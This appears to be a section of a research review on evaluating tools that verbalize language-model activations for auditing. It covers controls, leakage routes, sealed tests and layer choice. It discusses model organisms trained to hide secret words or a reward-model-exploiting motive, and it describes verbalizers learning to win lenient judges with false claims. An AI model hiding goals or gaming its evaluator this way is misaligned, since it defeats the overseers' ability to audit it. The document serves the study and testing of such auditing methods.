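In the example, the gain is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 and the penalty is log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61.

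Lek and colleagues tested 658 pairs. Joint training roughly doubled the total, from 0.6–1.1 nats after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 nats within a few hundred updates, so the descriptions became more specific to their texts. Most of the total came from the penalty, which late in training was 0.91–1.86 nats, depending on the model, while the gain was 0.31–0.49 nats.

Much of that imbalance is arithmetic, so it is weak evidence that the descriptions mislead more than they inform. Without a description, the judge gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, so the gain can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, while the penalty has no upper limit. In the example, the two descriptions are equally good and the penalty is still nearly three times the gain. The "wrong" description is also the right one for the other text, so a large penalty usually means that the judge read it correctly and confidently. Confident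 mistakes mainly reduce the gain. If the right description leads the judge to give the correct answer a probability of only 1%, the gain for that item is −3.9. A developer should therefore publish both parts, since a low gain can reveal errors that can't be seen in the total.

### Reconstruction above the floor

Reconstruction scores also need a mismatched control. They usually measure agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Activations from one layer often share a large common component, which makes their cosine similarity high even when they differ in other ways. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. A reconstructor that always predicted (10, 0), whatever the description, would score 0.995 on both.

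Dingeto corrects for this with a floor, the average cosine between reconstructions and activations from other items:

$$\tilde r = \frac{\cos(\hat h, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

A corrected score of 0 means chance performance, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The reconstructor that always predicts (10, 0) has a floor of 0.995, so its corrected score is 0. If another system averaged 0.90 on matched pairs and 0.60 on mismatched ones, its corrected score would be (0.90 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.75.

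For the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, Dingeto used a centred cosine, which removes most of the common component. The floor was then −0.001, so the correction made almost no difference, and the descriptions scored 0.84. FVE has a similar safeguard, because predicting the mean scores zero.

A score well above the floor shows that the description as a whole is specific to its activation, but it doesn't rule out copying from the text. When Dingeto gave the reconstructor the raw input text instead of a description, the score was only 0.27, and a paraphrase scored 0.24. This suggests the descriptions do more than restate the input. But the reconstructor was specialised in descriptions, and Dingeto accepts that this explains part of the gap.

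Bazzani and Mossing found a much smaller gap. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA that reads 12 positions. Copying a dozen tokens could account for about four-fifths of that NLA's score. The remaining 0.16 might reflect something the target model computed, or just earlier parts of the text. Anyone who reports a high FVE should include a baseline like this, using a reconstructor trained on raw text.

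The score also doesn't show that each claim came from the activation. When Dingeto replaced single claims in the NLA's descriptions with false ones, only about 2% of the replacements made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, because the test has low sensitivity, but a description can evidently score well even if most of its details have little effect on the reconstruction.

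### One text, several models

The most direct way to rule out text inversion is to run the same text through models with different knowledge. If the descriptions differ in ways that match the differences in knowledge, the text can't be the reason.

*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina et al., 2026) tested whether descriptions draw on the activation by using twelve Taboo organisms, three on each of four base models, that hid the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The NLAs were trained only on the base models. The three organisms on each base model processed the same prompts, none of which contained any of the three words. On these prompts, 12% to 25% of descriptions named the organism's own word, and at most 2.8% named another organism's word. A verbalizer that only recovered the text would have named each word equally often for all three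 organisms.

This is strong evidence that the word came from the activation, although it could still be a general mark left by fine-tuning. The control also works best when an auditor can look for a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, as with a Taboo organism. In an ordinary model, the cause of a behaviour is often in the prompt itself, so there may be no such concept to find.

### Swapping activations with the options fixed

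Some methods choose between candidate answers, and the candidates themselves can carry information. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) presents Concept Lens, which proposes phrases such as "black hole" and ranks them by how well they match an activation. The model sees the original prompt while proposing phrases, so it could produce a good list from the text alone.

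Gong and colleagues therefore tested the ranking step separately, using pairs of fill-in-the-blank sentences that depend on different unstated concepts. They kept the list of candidates fixed and replaced one sentence's activation with its partner's. The ranking shifted towards the partner's concept. Only the activation had changed, so it must have caused the shift.

The same design works for a verbalizer that answers multiple-choice questions. The tester asks the same two-option question about both activations in a pair, and the correct answer is different for each. A verbalizer that always picks the same option has an accuracy of 50% but never gets both answers in a pair right. One that guesses at random gets both right in 25% of pairs. The share of pairs with two correct answers is therefore more informative than plain accuracy. A high share still doesn't rule out text inversion, because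 the two activations come from different texts.

### CHIVE: does the tool add anything to the transcript?

Auditors usually have the transcript, so for them the practical question is whether a description helps them beyond it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this on ordinary models that nobody had fine-tuned to hide anything. Karvonen also led the original work on activation oracles. The pipeline that generates the test items is called CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits, and works as follows:

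1. The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, 30 times each.
2. A language model reads the responses and picks out an unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A separate judge checks how well the results support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the error occurred in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently misled the model.

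Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims are plausible because the agent had considered each one worth testing.

Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcript and the claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In other runs it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either target model, Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. Results were similar with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors. Karvonen and colleagues also revised the prompts by hand and had Claude Fable 5 optimise prompts and settings overnight, but neither made the tools more useful.

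The tools' output changed Opus's answers, sometimes for the better, but it was misleading or omitted the relevant information often enough to cancel the benefit. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. A judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other in the NLA output for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit changed the behaviour.

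Karvonen and colleagues applied the same kind of check to four case studies that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had published as examples of NLAs helping to explain odd behaviour. In one, a model ignored a calculator's wrong result because it had already worked out the answer itself. Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone. The NLAs may still have been useful for confirming these explanations, but the case studies don't show that anyone needed an NLA to come up with them.

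CHIVE shows that the descriptions added nothing useful to the transcript for this task, but they may still draw on the activations. As with the hint-influence test, the activations may not contain the answer, because a cause-and-effect relationship may be stored only in the model's weights. Some effects may also be impossible to predict without running the edited prompt.

### When a text-only reader is the wrong comparison

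Defenders of verbalizers can object that a text-only reader may infer more than the target model did. For example, one target held several facts about a user without concluding that the user was Irish. A capable reader would draw that conclusion from the transcript, but an accurate verbalizer would not report it, and so would score lower than the reader when asked whether the user is Irish.

This objection is sound for questions about the text or the world. Suppose a target model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and a text-only reader answers 90 correctly. A perfect verbalizer reports the target's conclusions, including its mistakes, so it gets 60 and looks far worse than the reader. If the tester grades against the target's own answers instead, the perfect verbalizer scores 100. The reader can score at most 70, by matching all 60 of the target's correct answers and making the same mistakes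 as the target on the 10 questions the reader gets wrong.

The objection applies less to the results of Li and colleagues. Their text-only reader was the same model as the target, so it had no advantage in knowledge or ability, yet LIT did no better than the reader on average. However, the reader saw the question, which may have prompted inferences that the target had no reason to make.

The objection is weaker still against CHIVE, where the correct answers are facts about the target's behaviour. Inferring more than the target did helps a reader only if it helps predict what the target will do. Opus also had the transcript in every run, so the tools only had to improve its predictions. But a predictor that strong may leave little room for improvement. Repeating CHIVE with a weaker predictor would show whether the choice of Opus hid a real benefit. Qwen3-8B is one candidate, since NLA descriptions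 did help it guess facts about authors.

A verbalizer can also infer more than the target did. In Li and colleagues' last experiment, the verbalizer had learned about the invented people but the target had not, and the verbalizer still scored just as well. Dropping the text-only reader because it can infer too much would make it harder to detect a verbalizer that does the same.

The right comparison depends on the purpose. An auditor who has the transcript should keep the text-only reader as the baseline, because a tool that adds nothing to the transcript isn't worth running. A researcher who wants to know whether a model has reached a conclusion by a certain layer needs items on which the target and the verbalizer disagree. Li and colleagues suggest collecting inputs that the two models answer differently on their own. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer when it receives the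 target's activations, its own knowledge and reasoning from recovered text are both unlikely explanations. The target's mistakes are especially useful because a verbalizer that reasons from the text will tend to correct them.

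## Leaks that splitting the data cannot remove

For most current systems, no test set can be strictly disjoint from all training stages. Developers can keep test documents out of every training file, but some stages don't consist of files they can split. The verbalizer starts from pretrained weights, learns to write from another model's guesses, and may be trained with rewards based on a third model's grades. Its developers then compare versions by their scores.

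Several of these leaks can change the verbalizer's score without changing how well it reads activations. Some raise the score and others lower it, by different amounts.

### Text the target model saw in pretraining

Activation oracles and both halves of an NLA usually start as copies of the target model, so they have already been trained on all of its pretraining data. Developers of open models rarely publish the full list of pretraining documents, so a tester should assume that any page from a public web crawl was among them.

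It's debatable whether this is a leak. The target's memories affect its activations, so an accurate description should sometimes mention them. When Claude Opus 4.6 worked on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that some NLA descriptions named the benchmark. If Opus had recognised it, an auditor would want to know. A test that uses only text unfamiliar to the target can't measure whether NLA descriptions reveal such recognition.

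The verbalizer is a copy of Opus, so its weights may also contain information about the benchmark. If the activation encoded only a bug report about a well-known web framework, the verbalizer could have added the benchmark's name itself. In another example, an NLA described a passage on Korean historical records as referring to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real chronicle that the passage did not mention. Either model could have supplied the title from memory. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* lists this as a confound separate from text inversion.

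The measurement should include what the target model has memorized but exclude what the verbalizer has memorized. An ordinary test can't separate the two, because one model is a copy of the other.

Newly written text avoids both kinds of memory if it is newer than the training data of every model involved, including the teacher and the judge. The date of a web crawl isn't enough, since a page collected this month may contain a recipe from 2015. Commissioned text is safer. However, a lower score on new text doesn't prove that memory inflated the score on old text. Activations on recent news may be harder to describe because the target's training data included less about the people in it. New and old texts should therefore match in subject, length and style. New text also won't stay clean for long, because the next generation of models may be trained on it.

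An easier option is to take old text and swap the names and facts before the target processes it. If a description then names the original person, that name came from memory, but the memory could be the target's or that of the model that wrote the description. A target that reads "Call me Robert" may well represent *Moby-Dick* in its activations. Swapping can also make a text so odd that the activations mostly encode surprise.

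When an evaluation shuffles facts between people, it needs to check that each person's new value differs from their original one, because two people can share a value. Karvonen and colleagues shuffled the facts in PersonaQA so that nobody kept the entry from their own row, yet in the example they print, Ahmed Hassan still likes Arabic pop. A verbalizer that guesses his favourite genre from his name would get credit for it.

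New text is better for a headline score, and swapped text is better for diagnosing what the verbalizer has memorized. Familiar text should stay in the test as a separate group, because auditors will use these tools on it too.

### When exposure lowers the score

Leakage usually makes a system look better than it is, but an oracle can also get worse at finding something that was present throughout its training. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five Taboo words. They trained some oracles on activations from these copies and one on activations from the original model, then asked each oracle to name the hidden words.

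| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Organism hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Organism hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

These figures are for organisms that gave hints freely and were fine-tuned only on Taboo data. Both kinds of oracle in the last two rows trained on a Taboo organism, so the 36-point difference between them must come from the particular word. The 23-point drop from the first row to the second is the effect of training on an organism at all.

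The oracle may have learned to ignore the word's trace because it was present in all the training activations while the answers never mentioned the word. Linear probes could still find the word inside the oracle, which suggests that the information reached the oracle but not its answers. Every oracle did worse on organisms that refused to discuss the secret, and the differences were smaller.

In another experiment, researchers trained oracles starting from two model organisms, one with a quirk about Italian food and one with a quirk about military submarines. The oracles rarely identified the quirk. But in the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, an NLA that started from the organism's own weights found the hidden motive. A tester therefore can't assume that a score with known exposure is an upper limit.

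### What the teacher leaves behind

An NLA keeps some of the teacher's habits after its warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that Claude's summaries have a characteristic layout of short paragraphs with bold topic headings, and that the NLAs still used this layout after joint training.

To test whether the content also lasts, researchers retrained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B with the public code and 20,000 web documents, changing only what Claude wrote for the warm start. In one version, every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Joint training removed the sentence within 100 iterations. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into each point. Carthage still appeared in 9% of descriptions after 100 iterations and in 0.6% after 200. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, so words that didn't help the reconstructor left less room for useful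 ones.

In the most revealing version, Claude had to write false statements related to the text. The researchers then ran the NLAs on 1,000 texts outside the training set, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged what share of the claims was plausible, meaning true of the text.

| | Ordinary teacher | Teacher writing falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
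| Plausible claims after warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Joint training almost closed the gap in reconstruction, but the NLA with the honest teacher still made about eleven times as many plausible claims. So the reward removed the teacher's irrelevant remarks but barely corrected the false ones. All the test texts were new, so holding out documents gave no protection against this leak.

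False descriptions can support good reconstruction in at least two ways. First, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when its description was supposed to be false. An NLA trained only on the last paragraph of Claude's summaries, which deals with the final word, reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the falsehoods may have varied with the text in regular ways that the reconstructor could learn.

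The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, and even its ordinary NLA was mostly wrong. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate. The text supported 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details. The teacher may matter less in such a system, or it may matter just as much, and the higher accuracy may only mean that the teacher guessed better.

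One remedy is to have the teacher summarise each test passage and then score only the claims in the verbalizer's description that the teacher didn't make. The remaining claims can't be copies of the teacher's guess about that passage. However, this also discards true claims that the verbalizer read from the activation if the teacher made them too. A developer could also train two NLAs with teachers from different companies and compare their descriptions of the same activations. A claim that only one NLA makes is more likely to reflect that NLA's teacher.

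Activation oracles also learn from a teacher model's answers. In Karvonen and colleagues' system-prompt data, the teacher could read the prompt when it wrote the answers, but in half of the training examples the oracle receives the activations of only one to three tokens. If the activations lack a detail that appears in the answer, training rewards the oracle for guessing it. A test set built from new prompts with the same pipeline would also reward such guesses.

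### Borrowed labels

Some developers save money by using a released NLA as the teacher for a new one, as one replication did with FineWeb pages. The new NLA's training files contain only FineWeb pages and descriptions, but its behaviour also depends on the web and chat data and Claude summaries that the released NLA learned from.

How much this matters depends on the test. If a page was in the released NLA's training data but the copy has never seen the page or a description of it, any advantage to the copy is indirect and probably small. The risk is much greater if the test measures agreement with the released NLA, because the copy learned to imitate it, including its mistakes. For example, if both describe a passage about cooking as being about chemistry, the copy gets a full score.

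A model card should therefore list every model that wrote training labels and the data each was trained on. None of these models should have been trained on the test documents or used to produce the correct answers.

### A judge that also supplied the reward

Bazzani and Mossing used Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge for the extra reward in their last 50 iterations, and its score accounted for about half of the variation in reward. They then used the same model, with a different prompt, to measure the share of accurate claims on 1,000 documents.

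No document needs to appear twice for this to be a leak. Suppose a share $a$ of claims is true, and the judge accepts all the true claims and a share $f$ of the false ones. The measured accuracy is

$$\text{measured} = a + (1-a)f$$

With $a = 0.40$ and $f = 0.05$, measured accuracy is 0.43. Training against the judge can raise $a$, but it can also teach the verbalizer to make false claims that the judge tends to accept. If $f$ rises to 0.20 and $a$ stays the same, measured accuracy rises nine points to 0.52, even though the verbalizer makes no more true claims than before.

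There is no evidence that this happened in Bazzani and Mossing's work. Fifty iterations leave little time to find a judge's weaknesses, and the judge could check most claims against the document. Still, their accuracy figure needs confirmation from a different judge more than their other results do. On Taboo, Opus guesses three words and the software compares them with the known secret, so a lenient judge can't count a wrong word as correct. Their MATH test is more vulnerable to a lenient judge, because Opus decides whether a description gives a plausible method for solving a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote the warm-start summaries, also judged most of their tests with planted concepts, but it only had to decide whether the text was about a given word, which leaves less room for shared taste to affect the result.

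The simplest remedy is to use one judge for the reward and a judge from a different developer for grading. Having people grade a sample also helps. Two of the NLA developers hand-graded 186 descriptions for signs that the target suspected a test, and they agreed with their automatic grader 97% of the time. If a judge supplied a reward during training, people need to grade descriptions produced after that training, since the verbalizer may have learned to trigger grading errors that were rare before.

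### Choosing prompts and recipes on the test

Even a choice made on validation data can leak information about the test set. Karvonen and colleagues picked their oracle prompts using validation prompts that were apparently for the same organisms as the test, so the choice could have suited those organisms' secrets.

The wording of a question can matter a great deal. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) used an activation oracle to test whether a model settles on an answer before it starts to reason. As a check on the oracle, the experiment included activations from tokens where the model had already stated its choice. The activations stayed the same while the question changed:

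| Question to the oracle | Correct |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

Anyone who tried only the first wording would have concluded that the oracle couldn't read the answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* therefore recommends testing each wording on a case with a known answer. But the last question also makes guessing easier. It names both options, so random guessing would get 8 of 16 right on average. All 16 cases also came from the group where the right answer was "walk", so an oracle that always chose that word would have got every one right, and a fair comparison needs cases with each answer.

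Training settings can have effects just as large. An oracle trained only on system-prompt questions scored 91% on the user-gender task at its best learning rate and 65% at the next best. For Claude Haiku 3.5, some changes to the learning rate moved yes-or-no and open-ended scores in opposite directions. Karvonen and colleagues chose their learning rate without using the reported tests, which kept the choice clean but gave a lower classification score than the best rate would have.

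When the wording is chosen by its score on the test set, some of the gain is luck and some is real. An auditor may not be able to reproduce even the real part, because finding the best wording requires examples where the answer is already known. Reporting the average score over several wordings fixed in advance better shows what an auditor would get.

Reuse also builds up across research groups. Karvonen and colleagues, Bazzani and Mossing, Blasi Núñez and colleagues, and Torrielli and colleagues all report results on Taboo organisms, and Bazzani and Mossing used the Qwen3-8B organisms that Karvonen and colleagues released. Bersia and Gaintseva trained their own, but "moon" is a secret word in at least four of these five projects. Each group keeps the methods that do well and later groups build on them, so the methods may come to suit a few common nouns even if nobody deliberately tunes on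 the test.

The secret words can also leak. Later models may be pretrained on these papers, and a judge that had memorized a list of 20 Taboo words could name the right one 15% of the time with three random guesses from the list. To detect this, a tester can give the judge descriptions of activations from the original model, which has no secret word, and count how often the judge still names a word from the list.

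Bauer and colleagues have released AObench, so other developers can now tune on it too. Public tests are still useful because they let groups compare methods and find mistakes. They work best as development data, with the final score coming from unpublished organisms and questions.

### How a sealed test works

A sealed test is one that the developers can't consult until they have fixed every choice. A detailed example comes from work on probes. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, had Gemma-4-31B choose between two routes through small graphs described in text. A probe then read the activation just before the answer and tried to identify a step on the route that the model had not chosen. The procedure was as follows:

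1. Sion generated a development set and a test set from different random seeds, each with 4,800 graphs, and checked that they shared no graph families, node names or prompt hashes.
2. Sion fixed the success criterion, the minimum sample size and 16 trained predictors, and recorded hashes of the predictors.
3. Gemma processed the test graphs, and Sion stored the activations separately from the correct answers.
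4. After verifying the hashes, Sion opened the test once for analysis and ran the evaluation, with no retraining or change of threshold afterwards.

Changing even one number in a file changes its hash, so anyone can later use the hashes to confirm that the evaluation used the predictors fixed beforehand.

The rules mattered because the development results were poor. The probe found the right step in both versions of a graph for only 3.0% of pairs, compared with 15.6% for a baseline that used simple features of the text and the model's choice. This gave Sion a strong reason to try another layer or scoring rule, but the protocol prohibited it. On the sealed test, the probe scored 2.0%, about 6 of 293 pairs, and the baseline scored 19.5%. Random guessing would give 2.8%.

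Sealing the test data doesn't fix a badly designed test. In Sion's first design, the correct answer was always the smallest reward printed in the prompt. An audit of 300 pilot graphs caught this before anyone studied any activations. After the test, further checks showed that the probe's method of representing candidate answers couldn't reliably recover even some labels printed in the prompt. The negative result was obtained honestly, but it is weak evidence about what Gemma's activations contain.

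Sion also points out that the seal relied on procedure, with an access log but no encryption to stop an administrator. A stronger arrangement for verbalizers would have an outside group hold the documents, organisms and answers. Developers would submit the whole system, including the question wordings, layer, token positions, number of samples and judge, and get back only a score. The group could publish a hash of the test file in advance to prove that it hadn't changed the questions. It would also need to limit submissions, because a developer who can submit fifty versions can tune on the scores alone.

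### Measuring how much each leak inflates a score

A developer can measure a leak by creating it on purpose. The developer takes a set of new documents and divides it at random into halves X and Y. System A is exposed to X through the route under study, system B is exposed to Y, and everything else about their training is the same. Both are then tested on both halves:

$$\text{inflation} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(A_X - A_Y) + (B_Y - B_X)\big]$$

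Here $A_X$ is system A's score on half X, and so on. Suppose A scores 74% on X and 66% on Y, while B scores 69% on X and 71% on Y. From A's scores alone, exposure appears to add 8 points. But B scores only 2 points higher on Y, the half it was exposed to, so the formula gives ½(8 + 2) = 5 points. The other 3 points of A's gap arise because X is easier than Y.

With 2,000 independent questions in each half, the standard error of the result is at most about 1.1 points, so a 5-point effect would be clear. With 200, the standard error could be as high as 3.5 points, and the same effect could easily be due to chance.

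The design needs some adaptation for each route:

| Leak | How the two systems differ | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Their starting weights trained further on X or on Y | Scores on X and Y |
| Teacher | Different models wrote the warm-start descriptions | Agreement with each teacher, and accuracy against independent answers |
| Borrowed labels | The labeller had trained on X or on Y | Scores on X and Y |
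| Judge | Different judges supplied the reward | Grades from both judges for both systems |
| Choice of prompt or recipe | One system, with settings chosen on X or on Y | Scores on X and Y |

For the judge, X and Y in the formula stand for the two judges instead of two halves of the data. If each system does better with the judge used to train it, the result is the average size of that advantage.

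Pretraining is the hardest case, because the target and the verbalizer normally share it. To separate their effects, testers can compare scores on documents that the target, the verbalizer, both or neither have trained on. If scores rise when only the target has trained on a document, the verbalizer is probably reporting what the target memorized, but if they rise when only the verbalizer has, it is filling in details from its own training. The experiment would add these documents at the end of training, where they probably leave a stronger trace than pages that appear once among trillions of tokens, so it would tend to overestimate the effect of ordinary pretraining. An effect close to zero would therefore mean that testers could use web pages from the pretraining data without much concern.

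## Reporting results by layer on a fixed holdout

Choosing the layer by its test score also leaks information. Many developers avoid this by picking one layer in advance and reporting only that one. Others argue that readers need results for every layer, because results from one layer can miss information that is plainly present a few layers earlier.

### Layer numbers and depths

"Layer 20" can mean the twentieth block or the twenty-first, depending on whether the count starts at 1 or 0. The NLAs that Anthropic released use layer numbers that start at 0. Lek and colleagues explain that a released NLA for layer K reads the output of block K, which is `hidden_states[K+1]` in the list that the usual software returns. Karvonen and colleagues also count from 0, so the injection point they call layer 1 is the oracle's second layer. For Llama and Qwen models, the last entry in the `hidden_states`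 list normally comes after the model's final normalisation step, so it differs from the raw output of the last block.

The ambiguity in layer numbering also affects depth percentages. Layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B is at 71% depth if calculated from its label (20/28), but 75% if calculated from the 21 blocks that have processed the text by that point (21/28). In an 80-layer model, the two figures differ by only about one percentage point. The depths in the table are based on the published label.

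| System | Target model and number of layers | Layer read | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released NLA | Qwen2.5-7B, 28 | 20 (list entry 21) | 71% |
| Released NLA | Gemma-3-12B, 48 | 32 (list entry 33) | 67% |
| Released NLA | Gemma-3-27B, 62 | 41 (list entry 42) | 66% |
| Released NLA | Llama-3.3-70B, 80 | 53 (list entry 54) | 66% |
| Claude NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | One each | About 67% |
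| Their NLA for the audit | Model organism built on Haiku 3.5 | One | Just under 50% |
| Baseline NLA of Bazzani and Mossing | Qwen3-8B, 36 | 24 | 67% |
| Their multilayer NLA | Qwen3-8B, 36 | 8 to 35, all at once | 22–97% |
| Activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues | Three open models | One of three layers per example | 25%, 50% or 75% |
| Their oracle for Claude | Haiku 3.5 | One | Middle |
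| Oracle from the developers of AObench | Qwen3-8B, 36 | 21 to 25, all at once | 58–69% |
| SAE feature explainer of Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 32 | One of 31 layers per feature | Almost the full range |

Apart from the audit, every single-layer NLA in the table reads from around two-thirds depth, so there is very little evidence about what an NLA trained at 30% depth would reveal.

### Evidence that the layer matters

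On classification, the oracles of Karvonen and colleagues did about equally well with activations from 25%, 50% and 75% depth, and also at 33% and 66%, which they had never trained on. They did much worse at 0% and 10%. These early layers probably contain less of the relevant information, but they are also unlike anything the oracles had trained on, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

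On all three secret-keeping tasks, however, the oracles scored lower at 75% depth than at 50%, even though they had trained equally on both. Classification scores alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer either depth. One possible explanation is that properties such as a text's topic persist through most of the model, while a hidden word is easy to read only over a narrower range of layers. The comparison covered only these two depths, so it doesn't show that 50% is the best depth for secret-keeping tasks.

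In the AObench sweep of Qwen3-8B's layers, performance peaked at layer 22 (reported as 62% depth). Feeding the oracle five neighbouring layers, 21 to 25, raised the score further, most of all on tasks that compare a fine-tuned model with its original. A single layer at about 65% depth reportedly gets most of the benefit. This doesn't contradict the secret-keeping results, because nobody had tested secrets between 50% and 75% depth. But the standard 50% setting was probably not the best choice for AObench's wider set of tasks.

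The most consequential example is the audit of the model organism that exploits reward models. The NLA from just before the midpoint surfaced reward-model terms, while the one from two-thirds depth surfaced only specific biases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues placed their other Claude NLAs at two-thirds depth, so an auditor who used the usual depth would have seen the biases but not the motive behind them.

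This comparison involves one organism and two NLAs from separate training runs, so some of the difference could be due to chance. Mentions of reward-model terms also spiked about halfway through training, and the developers don't know why. The spike suggests that the count depends on the checkpoint as well as the layer. Still, the result agrees with earlier research on the same organism, which found no feature for reward-model bias at later layers.

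The couplet about the carrot gives a weaker hint that the layer matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an NLA's description so that the planned rhyme was "mouse" instead of "rabbit", turned the edited text back into an activation, and replaced the original activation with it. This had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6. With Claude Haiku 3.5, they used an NLA from a layer that earlier work had linked to planning, and the poem consistently ended in "mouse". The two experiments used different models as well as different layers, so the layer is only one possible reason for the difference.

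Bazzani and Mossing found that a verbalizer may work better on activations from a layer it wasn't trained on. They trained an NLA on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, then gave it activations from other layers. For Taboo organisms hiding "snow", "ship", "moon", "jump", "smile" and "flag", it named the secret word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24. When they added a concept vector to the target model's activations at layer 12, the NLA reported the concept more reliably from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24.

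These results are striking because unfamiliar input should put the NLA at a disadvantage. However, the six organisms seem to be the ones out of 20 that showed the pattern, so the results show that an early layer can be the best one, but not how often this happens.

### The case for one layer and the case for all

The main argument for a single layer is that few developers could justify the compute to train for every layer just to add a table to an appendix. For Gemma-3-27B, the joint reinforcement learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. Repeating it for all 62 layers would take up to about 36,000 GPU-hours, before counting the warm starts. The true figure would be somewhat lower because the reconstructor for an early layer is a smaller model.

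Each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing it, so a late layer can still contain much of what earlier layers computed. A user will probably read one layer, so a careful evaluation of that layer is more useful to them than a rough evaluation of 62 layers. Testing more layers also makes it more likely that one will score well by chance.

The failures above are the reason to report every layer. An auditor who finds no hidden motive at two-thirds depth can't conclude that the model has none, and wouldn't learn this from a published score for that depth. The best layer also seems to vary with the question. If a developer reports only one layer, readers can't tell whether the system works over a broad range of layers or the developer found the only one where it works.

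Limiting the number of layers to save compute is much harder to justify for testing than for training. One run of the target model produces the activations of every layer. For Qwen3-8B, storing all 36 layers at one token position takes about 295 kilobytes at two bytes per number, so 2,000 test items need roughly 0.6 gigabytes. Generating the descriptions takes more resources. An NLA produces about 500 tokens per activation, so 2,000 items require about 1 million tokens at one layer and 36 million at all 36. A judge then has to read these descriptions, but the total compute is still small compared with training.

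A reasonable rule is therefore to report results for every layer the verbalizer trained on, plus a few layers between and beyond them. A developer with one NLA at one layer should report that layer and limit any claim to it. A claim that a model does *not* represent something requires results from more than one layer.

### What a score for a layer means

The meaning of a layer-by-layer result depends on how the developer trained the system.

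Training a separate verbalizer for each layer gives every layer a system suited to it, but each score then also depends on how well that training run went. If the NLA for layer 18 beats the one for layer 24 by three points, a different random seed might reverse the order. Bazzani and Mossing trained three seeds of each of their recipes and published the range. A comparison between separately trained layers needs the same, which triples the number of training runs.

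A single verbalizer trained on several layers removes this source of noise, because the same weights produce every score. It also takes far less compute, since the 10 GPU-hours for the Qwen3-8B oracle covered all three depths. But the layers share the training data, so a layer that supplied a tenth of the examples might score lower than one that supplied half, simply because the verbalizer trained on fewer examples from it. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this by splitting the examples equally across layers.

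Some systems read several layers at once, so their scores can't be assigned to a single layer. The multilayer NLA receives a token's activations from layers 8 through 35, but its reconstructor predicts only the layer 24 activation. Bazzani and Mossing saw no benefit from reconstructing more layers. The multilayer NLA did better than the single-layer NLA on the six Taboo organisms and on the concept added at layer 12, and about as well or better on the other tests. They point out that the gain on the added concept is unsurprising because the input now includes layer 12. They also suggest that the NLA may leave out useful information from other layers if it doesn't help reconstruct layer 24.

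A tester could learn which layer mattered in such a system by replacing one of the 28 activations with the same layer's activation from another document. Leaving that layer's slot empty would be a worse test, for the same reason that removing the activation altogether is a weak control.

A tester can also apply a verbalizer to layers it was not trained on, where a high score is much more informative than a low one. If an oracle trained at 25% and 50% depth succeeds at 33%, the information must be present there in a form the oracle can use. If it fails at 10%, the layer may lack the information or the oracle may be unable to read that layer. A linear probe can help distinguish these two causes. A table of results should clearly mark the layers not used in training the verbalizer, or readers will mistake an inability to read a layer for missing information.

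### Holding out a document at every layer

A document in the test set for one layer has to stay out of training for all layers, because each layer adds to the residual stream and activations from the same passage can stay similar from one layer to another. Suppose the activation at layer 18 has length 10, and the next six layers together add an update of length 4 at right angles to it. The activation at layer 24 then has length √116, or about 10.8, and its cosine similarity to the one at layer 18 is 10/10.8 = 0.93. The correct description of the passage has hardly changed either, so training a verbalizer to describe the first activation also helps it a great deal with the second.

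Random splits therefore cause the same problem across layers as they do across neighbouring tokens, because a test activation's counterparts from other layers usually end up in the training set.

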